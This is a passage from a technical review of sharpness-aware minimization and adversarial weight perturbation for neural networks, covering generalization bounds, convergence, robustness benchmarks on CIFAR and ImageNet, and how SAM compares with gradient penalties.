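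2. Take Q to be Gaussian noise around the trained weights w, with standard deviation σ, and P to be Gaussian noise around zero. KL(Q‖P) then grows with ‖w‖²/σ², so the bound is weaker for large weights and for small noise.
3. Assume that adding the noise does not reduce the loss on new data. The bound then also covers the trained model without noise.
4. Choose σ at roughly ρ/√n, for n weights, so that nearly all the noise falls inside the ball of radius ρ. The average training loss under noise is then at most the worst training loss in the ball, apart from a small correction.

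The loss on new data is therefore at most the worst training loss within a distance ρ of w, plus a term that grows with ‖w‖²/ρ². SAM minimises the worst training loss, and weight decay limits the other term.

Step 3 is a mild assumption for a trained network. The size of the bound is a bigger problem. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 is useless. Foret and colleagues' proof implies that the bound exceeds 1 whenever ‖w‖² is greater than ρ²(e^(4N/n) − 1). For a ResNet-18 with about 11 million weights, trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 with ρ = 0.05, this happens once the weight vector is longer than about 0.007, and the weight vectors of real networks are far longer than that.

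Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, argue that this loose bound also ranks training methods wrongly. The first three steps are about random noise. Step 4 introduces the worst case by replacing an average with a maximum, which makes the bound looser. If the bound explained SAM's success, training with random noise should work at least as well. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, random noise barely improved accuracy, while SAM with minibatches of 128 improved it substantially. Foret and colleagues had also found that worst-case perturbations worked better than random ones of the same length.

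Lower sharpness does not reliably mean better accuracy. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared a network trained by SAM on batches of 1,024 with one trained in the ordinary way on batches of 128. The SAM network was flatter but had higher test error on both CIFAR-10 (6.80% compared with 6.17%) and CIFAR-100 (28.31% compared with 25.06%).

These objections concern accuracy on unseen data. Someone who wants a network to withstand the worst weight changes within ρ can minimise the worst-case loss without relying on PAC-Bayes. SAM's effect on curvature is more relevant evidence for that purpose. Foret and colleagues trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and found that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was about 24 with ordinary training and 1.0 with SAM. Near a minimum, that would make the worst rise in loss from a small weight change about 24 times smaller, although rescaling the weights can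 also change the eigenvalues.

### How many examples share one perturbation

The objective has one perturbation for the whole training set, but the algorithm computes a new one for every minibatch. When Foret and colleagues split a minibatch across several chips, each chip computed its own perturbation from its share of the examples. They use *m* for the number of examples that share a perturbation, and *m*-sharpness for the average sharpness over groups of that size.

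The choice of m changes the objective. If two examples with gradients of +3 and −3 for the same weight share a perturbation, their gradients cancel, but if each has its own perturbation, both losses rise by about 3ρ. The average of the separate maxima is always at least as large as the maximum under a shared perturbation, so a small m makes the objective stricter.

A small m also gives better accuracy. Foret and colleagues saw test error fall as m fell, and found that m-sharpness predicted accuracy on unseen data better when m was smaller. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared m = 128 with the version of SAM that the theory describes, which computes each perturbation from the full training set. Only m = 128 gave a substantial gain.

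They tested two possible explanations for why a small m helps. The first was that a single uphill step finds the maximum more accurately when fewer examples are involved. This is true. For an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10 with m = 1,024, a 100-step search found up to ten times as much sharpness as a single step. But training with ten steps did not noticeably improve accuracy and only reduced the best ρ from 0.1 to 0.05. The second was a side effect of batch normalisation, a common layer whose behaviour depends on which examples it processes together. They replaced it with a layer without this dependence, but a small m still helped. They concluded that the stricter objective itself leads training to better solutions, and proved this for a simple class of linear networks.

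Wen and colleagues proved that the stochastic version of SAM reduces average sharpness, while the full-data version reduces worst-case sharpness, which supports the idea that the objective matters. A simple case shows how worst-case steps can reduce average sharpness. If a model with one output fits its data exactly under squared loss, each example's Hessian has only one non-zero eigenvalue, which equals its trace. With one perturbation per example, the largest rise in loss, averaged over examples, is ρ²/2 times the trace of the full Hessian. Random noise of the same length raises the loss by an average of ρ²/(2n) times the trace, where n is the number of weights. Both methods penalise the trace, but SAM does so n times more strongly, which may partly explain why worst-case perturbations work better than random ones.

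The best choice of m is less clear for weight robustness. A faulty chip or a rounded weight affects every example at once, so it corresponds to a single shared perturbation. Training with a small m guards against separate changes that could never occur together. This is a stricter requirement, but meeting it may use some of the network's capacity unnecessarily.

### The shape of the perturbation set

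SAM's ball suits weight changes whose total length is limited. If each weight's change is bounded separately, as in the worst-case model of rounding, the perturbation becomes ε = ρ sign(g). Foret and colleagues tried this perturbation on CIFAR-10 and got lower accuracy than with the ball, but they did not test the networks under rounding.

The box can also make a network lose features whose weights start small. Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, analysed simple networks that multiply each input feature by a product of weights, one from each layer. Suppose there are two layers, both weights for a useful feature are 0.3, and ρ = 0.5. Ordinary training would increase both. SAM first subtracts 0.5 from each, which gives −0.2. Since the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, its sign flips, and the update makes both weights smaller. Over many steps their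 product shrinks to zero and the network loses the feature. Weights that start above ρ grow as usual. If ρ is half the spacing of a rounding grid, the weights at risk are ones that rounding would set to zero anyway, but a larger ρ could remove weights that the network needs.

Neither the ball nor the box deals with the rescaling problem. Adaptive SAM, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains against adaptive sharpness, in which each weight moves in proportion to its size. Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026), in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, give its constraint and solution as

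‖T⁻¹ε‖₂ ≤ ρ, with ε = ρ T²g / ‖Tg‖₂

where T is a diagonal matrix that holds the absolute value of each weight, plus a small constant so that weights at zero can still move. Take the two-weight network from the first section, with the same loss and the same single training example, whose target is 1. The settings (1, 2) and (10, 0.2) both output 2x for positive x. With ρ = 0.1, and leaving out the small constant, the losses are:

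| | w = (1, 2) | w = (10, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before the perturbation | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Loss at SAM's perturbed weights | 0.75 | 2.00 |
| Loss at adaptive SAM's perturbed weights | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Adaptive SAM increases every weight by about 7% in both networks. It therefore suits errors that grow with the weights, as on analogue chips, but not errors of a fixed absolute size.

Zhong, Milsom and Murray (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon*, measure the perturbation of each layer's weight matrix by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. If this norm is at most ρ, the layer's output for an input x changes by at most ρ‖x‖. To find the steepest such perturbation, they decompose the layer's gradient matrix into its singular directions, along which it stretches inputs by different amounts, called singular values, and set all the non-zero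 values to ρ. For a gradient with singular values of 10 and 1, ordinary SAM would put almost the whole perturbation into the direction with the larger value, while the spectral version perturbs both directions by ρ.

Muon, an optimiser that many developers of large language models now use, treats its weight updates in a similar way. Zhong and colleagues therefore combined each kind of perturbation with Muon and with a more conventional optimiser. The table shows the percentage accuracy on ImageNet validation images, averaged over three runs.

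| Network and optimiser | No perturbation | Ball (ordinary SAM) | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small, AdamW | 74.26 | 79.17 | 78.71 |
| ViT-Small, Muon | 74.95 | 79.97 | 80.23 |
| ResNet-50, SGDW | 77.35 | 77.99 | 77.77 |
| ResNet-50, Muon | 77.05 | 77.84 | 78.55 |

The spectral perturbation was better than the ball with Muon and worse without it. For the vision transformer (ViT-Small), the shape of the perturbation mattered much less than having one, which added four to six points. All runs had the same number of epochs, so the SAM runs used about twice as many gradient computations. Zhong and colleagues did not test language models, and these accuracies are for unchanged weights. It is still unknown whether spectral perturbations make a network more tolerant of noise or rounding.

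### Convergence with a fixed radius

SAM's fixed step uphill provides information about curvature near a minimum, but also stops SAM from settling there. In the worked example, the factor 1 + ρh/‖g‖₂ grows without limit as the gradient shrinks, so the updates become too long and training never reaches (0, 0). It ends with w₁ at zero and w₂ jumping between 0.125 and −0.125. From 0.125, SAM moves uphill to 0.625, where the gradient is 2.5, and then subtracts 0.25 from the starting value of 0.125, giving −0.125.

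*Curvature-Scaled Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Oikonomou and Loizou, 2026) gives the general formula for a single weight with curvature 1, which jumps between ±ηρ/(2 − η) for learning rate η. *Stationarity Floors and Vanishing Perturbations in Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Adly and Le, 2026) shows that if the curvature never exceeds C, SAM is guaranteed to reduce the gradient's length only to about Cρ. It also gives a quadratic loss on which SAM stops at exactly that value. *Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima* (2023) had already shown similar limits for several kinds of loss.

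The effect on the loss can be tiny. On a five-dimensional test function with ρ = 0.001, Adly and Le found that SAM's gradient still had a length of 0.007 after 10,000 updates, but the loss was within 0.000002 of the best known value. In the single-weight formula, the jumps also shrink with the learning rate, which most training schedules lower towards the end.

The jumping may even be useful. In the worked example, w₁ eventually shrinks fivefold at every step while w₂ keeps jumping, so the gradient comes to point along w₂, the direction of greatest curvature. As discussed in the previous section, we need some reason to expect this alignment if we measure curvature along the gradient. In this example, SAM's dynamics produce it.

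In real networks the alignment is only partial. In *X-SAM*, Duan, Chen and Guan (2026) trained a six-layer image classifier with SAM and measured the angle between its update gradient and the direction of greatest curvature. The angle was between 80° and 100° for about 45% of training, which they take as a sign that SAM often fails to reduce the largest eigenvalue. But two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so angles outside that range for more than half of training suggest considerable alignment.

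Several methods restore convergence by shrinking the perturbation along with the gradient. Adly and Le cap the radius at a fraction of ‖g‖₂/C and prove that the gradient then goes to zero. An older variant uses ε = ρg, without dividing by the gradient's length. It converges on losses with limited curvature if ρ is small enough, but Oikonomou and Loizou show that it can diverge where the loss is steep. On the loss x⁴/4, starting from x = 4, it reached about 10¹¹ in two updates. To prevent this, they divide both the perturbation and the update by an estimate of the local curvature. In training without momentum or weight decay, a ResNet-20 scored 91.01% on CIFAR-10 with their method and 90.60% with SAM.

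These remedies have a serious drawback for weight robustness. If the perturbation vanishes at the minimum, so does the pressure to find a flat one, a weakness shared with gradient penalties. Rounding errors and hardware noise do not shrink as training converges. *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (2026) instead chooses a target rise in loss and calculates the radius needed to reach it. That radius grows as the gradient shrinks and can become too large, so the method caps it and lowers the target to zero at the end of training. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) adjusts the radius at each step to the local sharpness.

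*VASSO* (2025) proves that SAM with minibatches converges as fast as ordinary minibatch training, up to a constant factor. Such proofs generally rely on a radius that shrinks as training gets longer, so they do not rule out the jumping that a fixed radius causes. Jacobson and colleagues found that a large fixed radius can also stall training much earlier, by driving SAM into flat regions where the loss is still high but the gradient is too small to make progress. This limits SAM's use against the strong weight noise covered in a later section.

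## Adversarial weight perturbation: perturbing inputs and weights together

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) follows almost the same steps as SAM but has a different purpose. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) added it to adversarial training, the main method for making image classifiers withstand manipulated images. At each step, AWP alters both the training images and the weights to raise the loss. Its published gains are in input robustness and do not show how well a network tolerates changes to its weights.

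### Adversarial training and robust overfitting

A change too faint for people to notice can make a classifier mislabel an image. The usual test on CIFAR-10 lets an attacker change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defences by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists an ordinary network that labels 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly and 0.00% after such an attack.

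Adversarial training replaces the ordinary loss with an adversarial loss:

L_adv(w) = the average, over training examples, of the highest loss that any allowed change to the image can cause at weights w

The algorithm typically finds harmful changes using projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random change within the bound. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has left the bound. After about ten steps, it updates the weights using the altered images.

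Robust accuracy is the percentage of test images that a model still labels correctly after an attack. A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. AutoAttack, a stronger test than PGD alone, combines four attacks and counts an image as correct only if all four fail. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), when Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published defences, robust accuracy was lower than first reported for all but one, often by over ten points. AutoAttack results are therefore better evidence of robustness than PGD results.

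Adversarial training overfits much more than ordinary training. Wu and colleagues adversarially trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, and its final robust accuracy was 84% on the training images but only 43% on the test images. For ordinary training, they put the gap between training and test accuracy at under 10 points. Robust accuracy on the test images peaked at epoch 103, just after the first cut in the learning rate, then declined while it kept rising on the training images. This decline is called robust overfitting. Early stopping avoids it by using the network saved at the best epoch, but gives up later progress on the training images, where robust accuracy was only about 60% at epoch 100.

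Wu and colleagues suspected that sharpness was involved, so they moved the weights in random directions, scaled to the size of each filter, and measured the adversarial loss along the way. Earlier studies had found no clear pattern, but they had reused images designed to attack the original weights, which underestimates the loss at the new weights. Wu and colleagues ran a new attack at each point and found that the loss was flat around the weights until the best epoch and became steeper as the gap between training and test accuracy widened.

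The pattern held for other networks and datasets. With two other learning-rate schedules, the gap opened later, at around epochs 120 and 175, and the loss became steeper at the same times. But the learning rate was falling in each case, and it can affect both sharpness and overfitting, so this correlation does not prove that sharpness causes the gap. Flatness was also not enough for high robust accuracy on test images, since early stopping gave the flattest network of the methods compared but not the most robust one.

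### The objective and the algorithm

AWP minimises the worst adversarial loss near the current weights:

minimise over w: the maximum of L_adv(w + v) over all v with ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖w_l‖ in every layer l

Here w_l holds the weights of layer l, v_l is the change to them, and γ is a small number. If γ is 0.005, for example, the change to each layer can be at most 0.5% of the length of its weight vector. The objective contains two maximisations because L_adv already includes the worst change to each image. Each image has its own change, while the whole minibatch shares one weight perturbation.

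One training step works as follows:

1. Use PGD to find harmful versions of the minibatch's images at the current weights w.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss on those images with respect to the weights, and set v_l = γ‖w_l‖ g_l/‖g_l‖ in each layer.
3. Compute the gradient on the same images at w + v.
4. Return to w and subtract the learning rate times the gradient from line 3.

The algorithm does not search for new images after moving the weights, although the worst images for w + v may differ from those for w. Wu and colleagues tried alternating between images and weights up to three times, and taking five or ten uphill steps in the weights. Neither helped much, so they kept the simple version, which makes adversarial training take about 8% longer.

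Lines 2 to 4 are SAM with another loss and another perturbation set:

| | SAM | AWP |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Ordinary loss on unaltered examples | Adversarial loss on manipulated images |
| Size of the weight perturbation | One radius ρ for all weights together | A fraction γ of the weights' length in each layer |
| Purpose | Accuracy on unseen ordinary examples | Accuracy on unseen manipulated images |

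SAM divides one total perturbation length among the layers, so a layer with a small gradient hardly moves, whereas AWP moves every layer as far as its own bound allows. AWP's scaling also partly solves the rescaling problem. In the two-weight example from the previous section, SAM raised the loss much more at (10, 0.2) than at the equivalent setting (1, 2). AWP with γ = 0.1 increases each weight by 10%, which raises the loss from 0.50 to about 1.01 at both settings.

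This works when the rescaling multiplies a whole layer by one number. If the rescaling instead multiplies the weights going into a single unit by 10 and divides the weights coming out of it by 10, AWP's perturbation can affect the network differently than before the rescaling. Adaptive SAM handles both cases because it scales each weight's movement separately.

Wu and colleagues justify AWP with a PAC-Bayes argument that, like the one for SAM, replaces an average over random noise with a worst case.

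### The results from 2020

Wu and colleagues first compared adversarial training with and without AWP on PreAct ResNet-18. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs. The attack is PGD with 20 steps and changes each pixel by at most 8/255. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset and method | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, last epoch | Accuracy on unaltered images, best epoch |
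|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 52.79 | 44.44 | 85.57 |
| CIFAR-10, with AWP | 55.39 | 54.73 | 82.00 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 27.22 | 20.82 | 56.33 |
| CIFAR-100, with AWP | 30.71 | 30.28 | 54.19 |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 53.36 | 44.49 | 92.18 |
| SVHN, with AWP | 59.12 | 55.87 | 93.85 |

AWP nearly eliminated the decline in robust accuracy after the best epoch on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy by 10.3 points at the last epoch but only 2.6 at the best epoch, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 3.6 points. When the attacker's total change to the image was limited to a length of 128/255, AWP raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.15% to 72.69% and slightly raised accuracy on unaltered images.

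Wu and colleagues then added AWP to five kinds of adversarial training and tested the networks with AutoAttack. TRADES adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for changing the prediction when the image changes. MART emphasises images that the network gets wrong. Pre-training starts from a network trained on other data, and RST adds 500,000 images labelled by another model. The first three rows are for WideResNet-34-10 and the last two for WideResNet-28-10, a shallower version.

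| Method, on CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, without AWP | AutoAttack, with AWP | Unaltered images, without AWP | Unaltered images, with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.60 | 54.04 | 86.07 | 85.57 |
| TRADES | 53.08 | 56.17 | 84.65 | 85.36 |
| MART | 51.10 | 54.23 | 84.17 | 84.43 |
| Pre-training | 54.92 | 57.39 | 87.89 | 88.33 |
| RST | 59.53 | 60.05 | 89.69 | 88.25 |

AWP helped in every row, by 0.5 to 3.1 points. The choice of attack also affected how MART compared with plain adversarial training. Without AWP, MART scored 2.5 points higher under PGD with 20 steps, but 1.5 points lower under AutoAttack.

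The results depend on the size of the weight perturbation, γ. On PreAct ResNet-18, values between 0.001 and 0.005 gave clear improvements. At γ = 0.02 the loss was flattest and the gap between training and test accuracy was smallest, but robust accuracy fell on both the training and test images.

Random weight perturbations barely changed robust accuracy up to γ = 0.3 and reduced it from γ = 0.6. They made the loss about as flat as AWP did at γ = 0.005 only when γ was 1, a perturbation as long as the layer's weight vector. A small random step hardly raises the loss because it is almost perpendicular to the gradient. This result is not evidence against using random weight perturbation for noisy chips, where the aim is to tolerate random noise.

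### Input robustness and weight robustness

All the accuracies above are for networks whose weights were left unchanged after training. Wu and colleagues did not round the weights or measure accuracy under weight noise. Their closest evidence is their plots of adversarial loss along random directions in weight space, which were flatter for the AWP networks. This suggests some tolerance of weight changes, but the plots show loss on manipulated images, and a user of a noisy chip would mostly want to know the accuracy on ordinary ones. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) treats weight robustness as a separate property related to flatness, and notes that few works study it explicitly.

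Adversarial training alone leaves a network sensitive to changes in its weights. Wu and colleagues perturbed the weights of a network trained without AWP and found that a worst-case change of only 0.5% per layer greatly increased its adversarial loss, while random changes had an obvious effect only at γ = 1. This agrees with the results of Tsai and colleagues in the first section.

Training for more weight robustness can reduce input robustness. In *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) trained PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with AWP perturbations ranging from one-eighth to eight times a reference size. Small perturbations improved the best robust accuracy somewhat, and large ones reduced it significantly. Yu and colleagues think that a network must use some of its capacity to withstand large weight perturbations, which leaves less for withstanding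 manipulated images. They conclude that neither kind of robustness improves the other and that AWP's gain comes mainly from suppressing robust overfitting.

The figures from 2020 support the second conclusion. On CIFAR-10, early stopping alone raises the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training from 44.44% to 52.79%, which is most of the gain AWP achieves by the last epoch. The evidence for the capacity explanation is weaker. Wu and colleagues found that robust accuracy fell on the training images too when γ was large, so large perturbations may simply make training harder. Yu and colleagues varied the perturbation used in training but did not measure how well the finished networks tolerated weight changes.

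In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues let only some of the manipulated images influence the weight perturbation. Using low-loss images alone eliminated robust overfitting, while using high-loss images did not prevent it and lowered robust accuracy. They infer that robust overfitting comes from memorising easy images.

Their own method, robust weight perturbation, therefore counts only images whose loss is below a threshold. On CIFAR-10 the threshold is 1.7, so an image counts if the network gives its correct label a probability of more than about 18%. The method takes up to ten uphill steps in the weights and stops sooner if every image's loss is above the threshold. Early in training it perturbs the weights little or not at all, because guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, which is above the threshold.

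On PreAct ResNet-18, this raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from AWP's 55.54% to 58.55% under PGD with 20 steps. For WideResNet-34-10, Yu and colleagues also used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which maximises the lead of a wrong answer over the right one instead of the usual loss:

| Method, on CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 55.47 | 54.51 |
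| With AWP | 58.57 | 55.78 |
| With robust weight perturbation | 62.87 | 56.62 |
| TRADES | 56.05 | 53.67 |
| With AWP | 59.20 | 55.92 |
| With robust weight perturbation | 60.45 | 58.07 |

With plain adversarial training, the advantage over AWP shrank from 4.3 points under PGD to 0.8 under Carlini–Wagner, so much of it probably came from making the usual loss harder to attack. With TRADES, the advantage was 1.3 points under PGD and 2.2 under Carlini–Wagner, which looks like a real gain.

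### Where AWP stands on RobustBench

Wu and colleagues' networks ranked first on the AutoAttack leaderboard in 2020, both with and without extra training data. RobustBench later replaced that leaderboard. To keep its comparisons fair, Croce and colleagues accept only networks that involve no randomness and have usable gradients. They also invite stronger attacks in case AutoAttack overestimates a defence's robustness.

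The ranking published with their software has entries up to 2024. For CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, it lists 76 networks, including the undefended one. The TRADES network with AWP is 55th, at 56.17%, and the RST network with AWP is 32nd, at 60.04%, while the top network is at 73.71%.

That leader does not use AWP. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), using TRADES, weight averaging during training, and 300 million synthetic images from generative models. They followed a 2023 recipe by Wang and colleagues. The second entry is a network modified after training, and the third is another of Bartoldson and colleagues' networks. The fourth uses Wang and colleagues' approach with a modified architecture, and the fifth is Wang and colleagues' own best network.

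Much of the progress since 2020 came from data. Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10, trained on synthetic images, scores 67.31%, 7.3 points more than the AWP network of the same architecture trained with 500,000 extra images. If AWP works mainly by suppressing overfitting, it should matter less for a network that rarely sees the same image twice. The small gain for RST in 2020 fits this explanation. Pre-training gained more from AWP despite its extra data, but its final phase still repeated the CIFAR-10 images for 50 epochs. Adding AWP to a training run with hundreds of millions of images would test the explanation directly.

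Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas to their training runs and predicted that robust accuracy will plateau near 90%, even with more data and larger networks. In a small study, they estimated that people also reach about 90% on the attacked images, because some of the images no longer look like the object on their label.

### SAM without manipulated images

SAM trains only on unaltered examples, but it may still make a network somewhat more robust to changes in its input. Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. Changing the input by δ adds Wδ to the layer's output, and changing the weights by Δ adds Δx. If Δ = Wδxᵀ/‖x‖², the two changes have the same effect on the output. A network that tolerates every weight change of that size therefore also tolerates this input change. But each image needs a different Δ, and SAM uses one perturbation for the whole minibatch, so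 its protection should be weaker than that of adversarial training.

Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, analysed a simple classifier that uses one stable feature, which small input changes cannot flip, and many weak features that such changes can flip. They proved that SAM and adversarial training both make the classifier rely more on the stable feature, but SAM's effect is small. If the weak features have an average strength of 0.1, adversarial training with input changes of up to 0.05 doubles the relative weight of the stable feature. By their approximation, SAM with a radius of 0.05 increases it by about 0.2%. The two values of 0.05 are not directly comparable, because one limits changes to the inputs and the other limits changes to the weights, but SAM's effect grows only with the square of its radius.

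They also trained PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked it using PGD with ten steps. The bounds were far smaller than the usual 8/255 per pixel:

| Training | Unaltered images | Changes up to 1/255 | Changes up to 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6 | 39.6 | 8.9 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7 | 56.1 | 15.6 |
| Adversarial training, total change of length up to 16/255 | 94.5 | 82.2 | 61.7 |
| Adversarial training, changes up to 8/255 per pixel | 84.2 | 81.5 | 78.4 |

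SAM's gain was 16.5 points at the smaller bound and 6.7 at the larger. The SAM network's robust accuracy had already fallen to 15.6% at 2/255, so it would probably be close to zero at 8/255.

In *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) used AutoAttack to repeat the comparison, for changes with a total length of up to 32/255. SAM raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 31.7% to 51.8%, so a weak attack does not explain the gain. Two adversarially trained networks scored 79.5% and 84.8% in the same test, and adding AWP raised their scores to 80.1% and 86.3%.

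Their headline result, a rise from 3.4% to 25.4% on CIFAR-100, exaggerates SAM's effect. The 3.4% is for a network trained with the Adam optimiser, while ordinary minibatch gradient descent gave 11.4%. On CIFAR-10, the gains were also much smaller for two other architectures: 2.4 points for a WideResNet and 2.9 for a vision transformer. The paper's exact figures may be unreliable, since one table gives 47.8% for SAM on CIFAR-10 with ρ = 0.3 and another gives 57.8%. All three researchers behind the 2023 paper also worked on this one, and no independent group seems to have repeated the experiments.

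Zhang and colleagues recommend SAM as a less compute-intensive substitute for adversarial training when accuracy on unaltered images matters more. The CIFAR-10 results in the table above weaken that recommendation, because mild adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only 0.1 points and gave far more robustness than SAM. The recommendation is better supported on CIFAR-100, where Wei and colleagues measured 78.7% accuracy on unaltered images with SAM and 74.8% with the same mild adversarial training. However, robust accuracy at 1/255 was 28.3% with SAM and 52.8% with adversarial training.

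## Where gradient penalties and weight perturbation agree and where they part

A gradient penalty and SAM produce the same training updates if the curvature of the loss stays constant over the distance that SAM moves the weights. In real networks the curvature often changes within that distance, and an exact gradient penalty can then reduce accuracy where SAM improves it. Finite-difference penalties behave more like SAM because they also use a gradient computed at a nearby point in weight space.

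### The argument for equivalence

SAM moves the weights from w to w + ρu, where u is the gradient g scaled to length 1. The loss there is

L(w + ρu) = L(w) + ρ‖g‖₂ + ½ρ² uᵀHu + terms in ρ³ and higher powers

where uᵀHu is the curvature in the direction u. If ρ is small enough, only the first two terms matter. Together they are the loss with a gradient penalty, with λ = ρ.

How small ρ has to be depends on the gradient. For the loss ½(3w₁² + 4w₂²) from the section on SAM, with ρ = 0.5, the penalty term is 2.5 and the curvature term is 0.455 at (1, 1). At (0.01, 0.01), the penalty term falls to 0.025, but the curvature term is still 0.455. Near a minimum, the penalised loss therefore leaves out most of the rise that SAM is meant to reduce.

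The updates agree better than the losses do. The gradient at SAM's perturbed weights is

∇L(w + ρu) = g + ρHu + terms in ρ² and higher powers

Since Hu is the gradient of ‖g‖₂, the first two terms are the gradient of L + ρ‖g‖₂. The remaining terms come from changes in curvature between w and w + ρu. A quadratic loss has no such changes, so the match is exact for any ρ. At (1, 1) in the example:

- SAM computes the gradient at (1.3, 1.4), which is (3.9, 5.6).
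- A gradient penalty with λ = 0.5 adds 0.5 × (1.8, 3.2) to the ordinary gradient of (3, 4), which also gives (3.9, 5.6).

The exact match depends on SAM's shortcut of treating the perturbation as a constant when computing the gradient. On a quadratic loss, SAM as used in practice therefore follows the gradient penalty exactly but its worst-case objective only approximately.

With this penalty, as with SAM, the weights do not settle at the minimum, because the penalty's gradient, Hu, does not shrink as they approach it. The squared penalty ½‖g‖₂² avoids this problem. It corresponds to the variant of SAM that moves the weights by ρg, without dividing by the gradient's length. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that SAM can improve accuracy without this division.

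*Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* treats the penalty term as a flaw in SAM. It argues that SAM's loss mostly reflects the length of the gradient, which accounts for 85% of the rise at (1, 1) in the example. Its method fixes the first-order rise at c, aiming to make the curvature term the main influence. But this method also treats the perturbation as a constant, so on a quadratic loss its update gradient is g + cHg/‖g‖₂². That is the gradient of L + c log‖g‖₂, so the method still penalises the logarithm of the gradient norm.

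### When the curvature changes along the step

The two methods give different results on a simple loss with a kink. Suppose that a model has one weight, w, which is currently 0, and that the loss has slope 1 below w = 0.05 and slope 5 above it. Both ρ and λ are 0.1.

The exact penalty uses the slope and curvature at w = 0. The curvature there is zero, so the penalty adds nothing to the update gradient, which is 1. SAM computes the gradient at w = 0.1, beyond the kink, and gets 5. Increasing the weight by 0.1 would raise the loss by 0.3, while the first-order estimate is 0.1. An exact penalty can therefore fail to account for a steep rise in the loss well within the perturbation radius.

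A finite-difference penalty can give either answer, depending on the distance r between its two gradients. Zhao and colleagues write the update formula from the section on gradient penalties as

(1 − α)g₁ + αg₂, with α = λ/r

Here g₁ is the gradient at w and g₂ is the gradient a distance r uphill. SAM is the case α = 1, where one number sets both how far away to compute the second gradient and how strongly to penalise. For the loss with the kink, keeping λ at 0.1 and changing only r gives:

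| Method | Weight for g₂ | α | Update gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact penalty | – | – | 1 |
| Finite difference, r = 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 | 1 |
| Finite difference, r = 0.1 (the same as SAM) | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
| Finite difference, r = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3 |

This dependence on r comes from the averaging of curvature described earlier, for which Karakida and colleagues give an exact formula. In terms of u, it is

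[∇L(w + ru) − ∇L(w)] / r = H̄u

where H̄ is the average of the Hessian along the line from w to w + ru. In the example with r = 0.1, the slope rises by 4 over a distance of 0.1, so the average curvature is 40. Multiplying this by λ and adding the original slope gives 5. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) applies the same idea to SAM and shows that its gradient is determined by g and the path-averaged Hessian, with no error at any order in ρ. SAM and the exact penalty therefore differ in which Hessian they use. The exact penalty uses the Hessian at w, and SAM uses its average along the step.

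Smoothing the kink does not fix the exact penalty. If the slope rises steadily from 1 to 5 between w = 0.045 and w = 0.055, the curvature is 400 in that band and zero elsewhere. The exact penalty still has no effect at most weights, but at w = 0.05 it raises the update gradient from 3 to 43. SAM's average spreads the same information over a wider range of weights.

Changes in curvature also make SAM and the exact penalty behave differently near a minimum. For example, the loss ½vx² has two weights, x and v, where v is positive. Every point with x = 0 is a minimum, and the curvature there in the x direction is v, so minima with smaller v are flatter. At x = 0.001 and v = 10, with ρ = λ = 0.1, the part of the update gradient that reduces v is about 0.0051 for SAM and 0.0001 for the exact penalty, so SAM's push towards flatter minima is about 50 times as strong. As x approaches zero, the exact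 penalty's push vanishes, while SAM's approaches ½ρ². This is the zero-gradient problem again, and it doesn't show up on a quadratic loss because the curvature is the same at every point.

### Uphill and downhill differences

Karakida and colleagues compared three ways of computing a squared gradient penalty: a forward difference, which takes its second gradient uphill from w; a backward difference, which takes it downhill; and double backpropagation. The table shows each method's best test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

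| Network and data | Forward difference | Backward difference | Double backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer perceptron, CIFAR-10 | 58.6 | 58.3 | 57.6 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 87.0 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10, augmented images | 96.1 | 95.9 | 95.9 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 71.9 | 71.2 | 70.3 |
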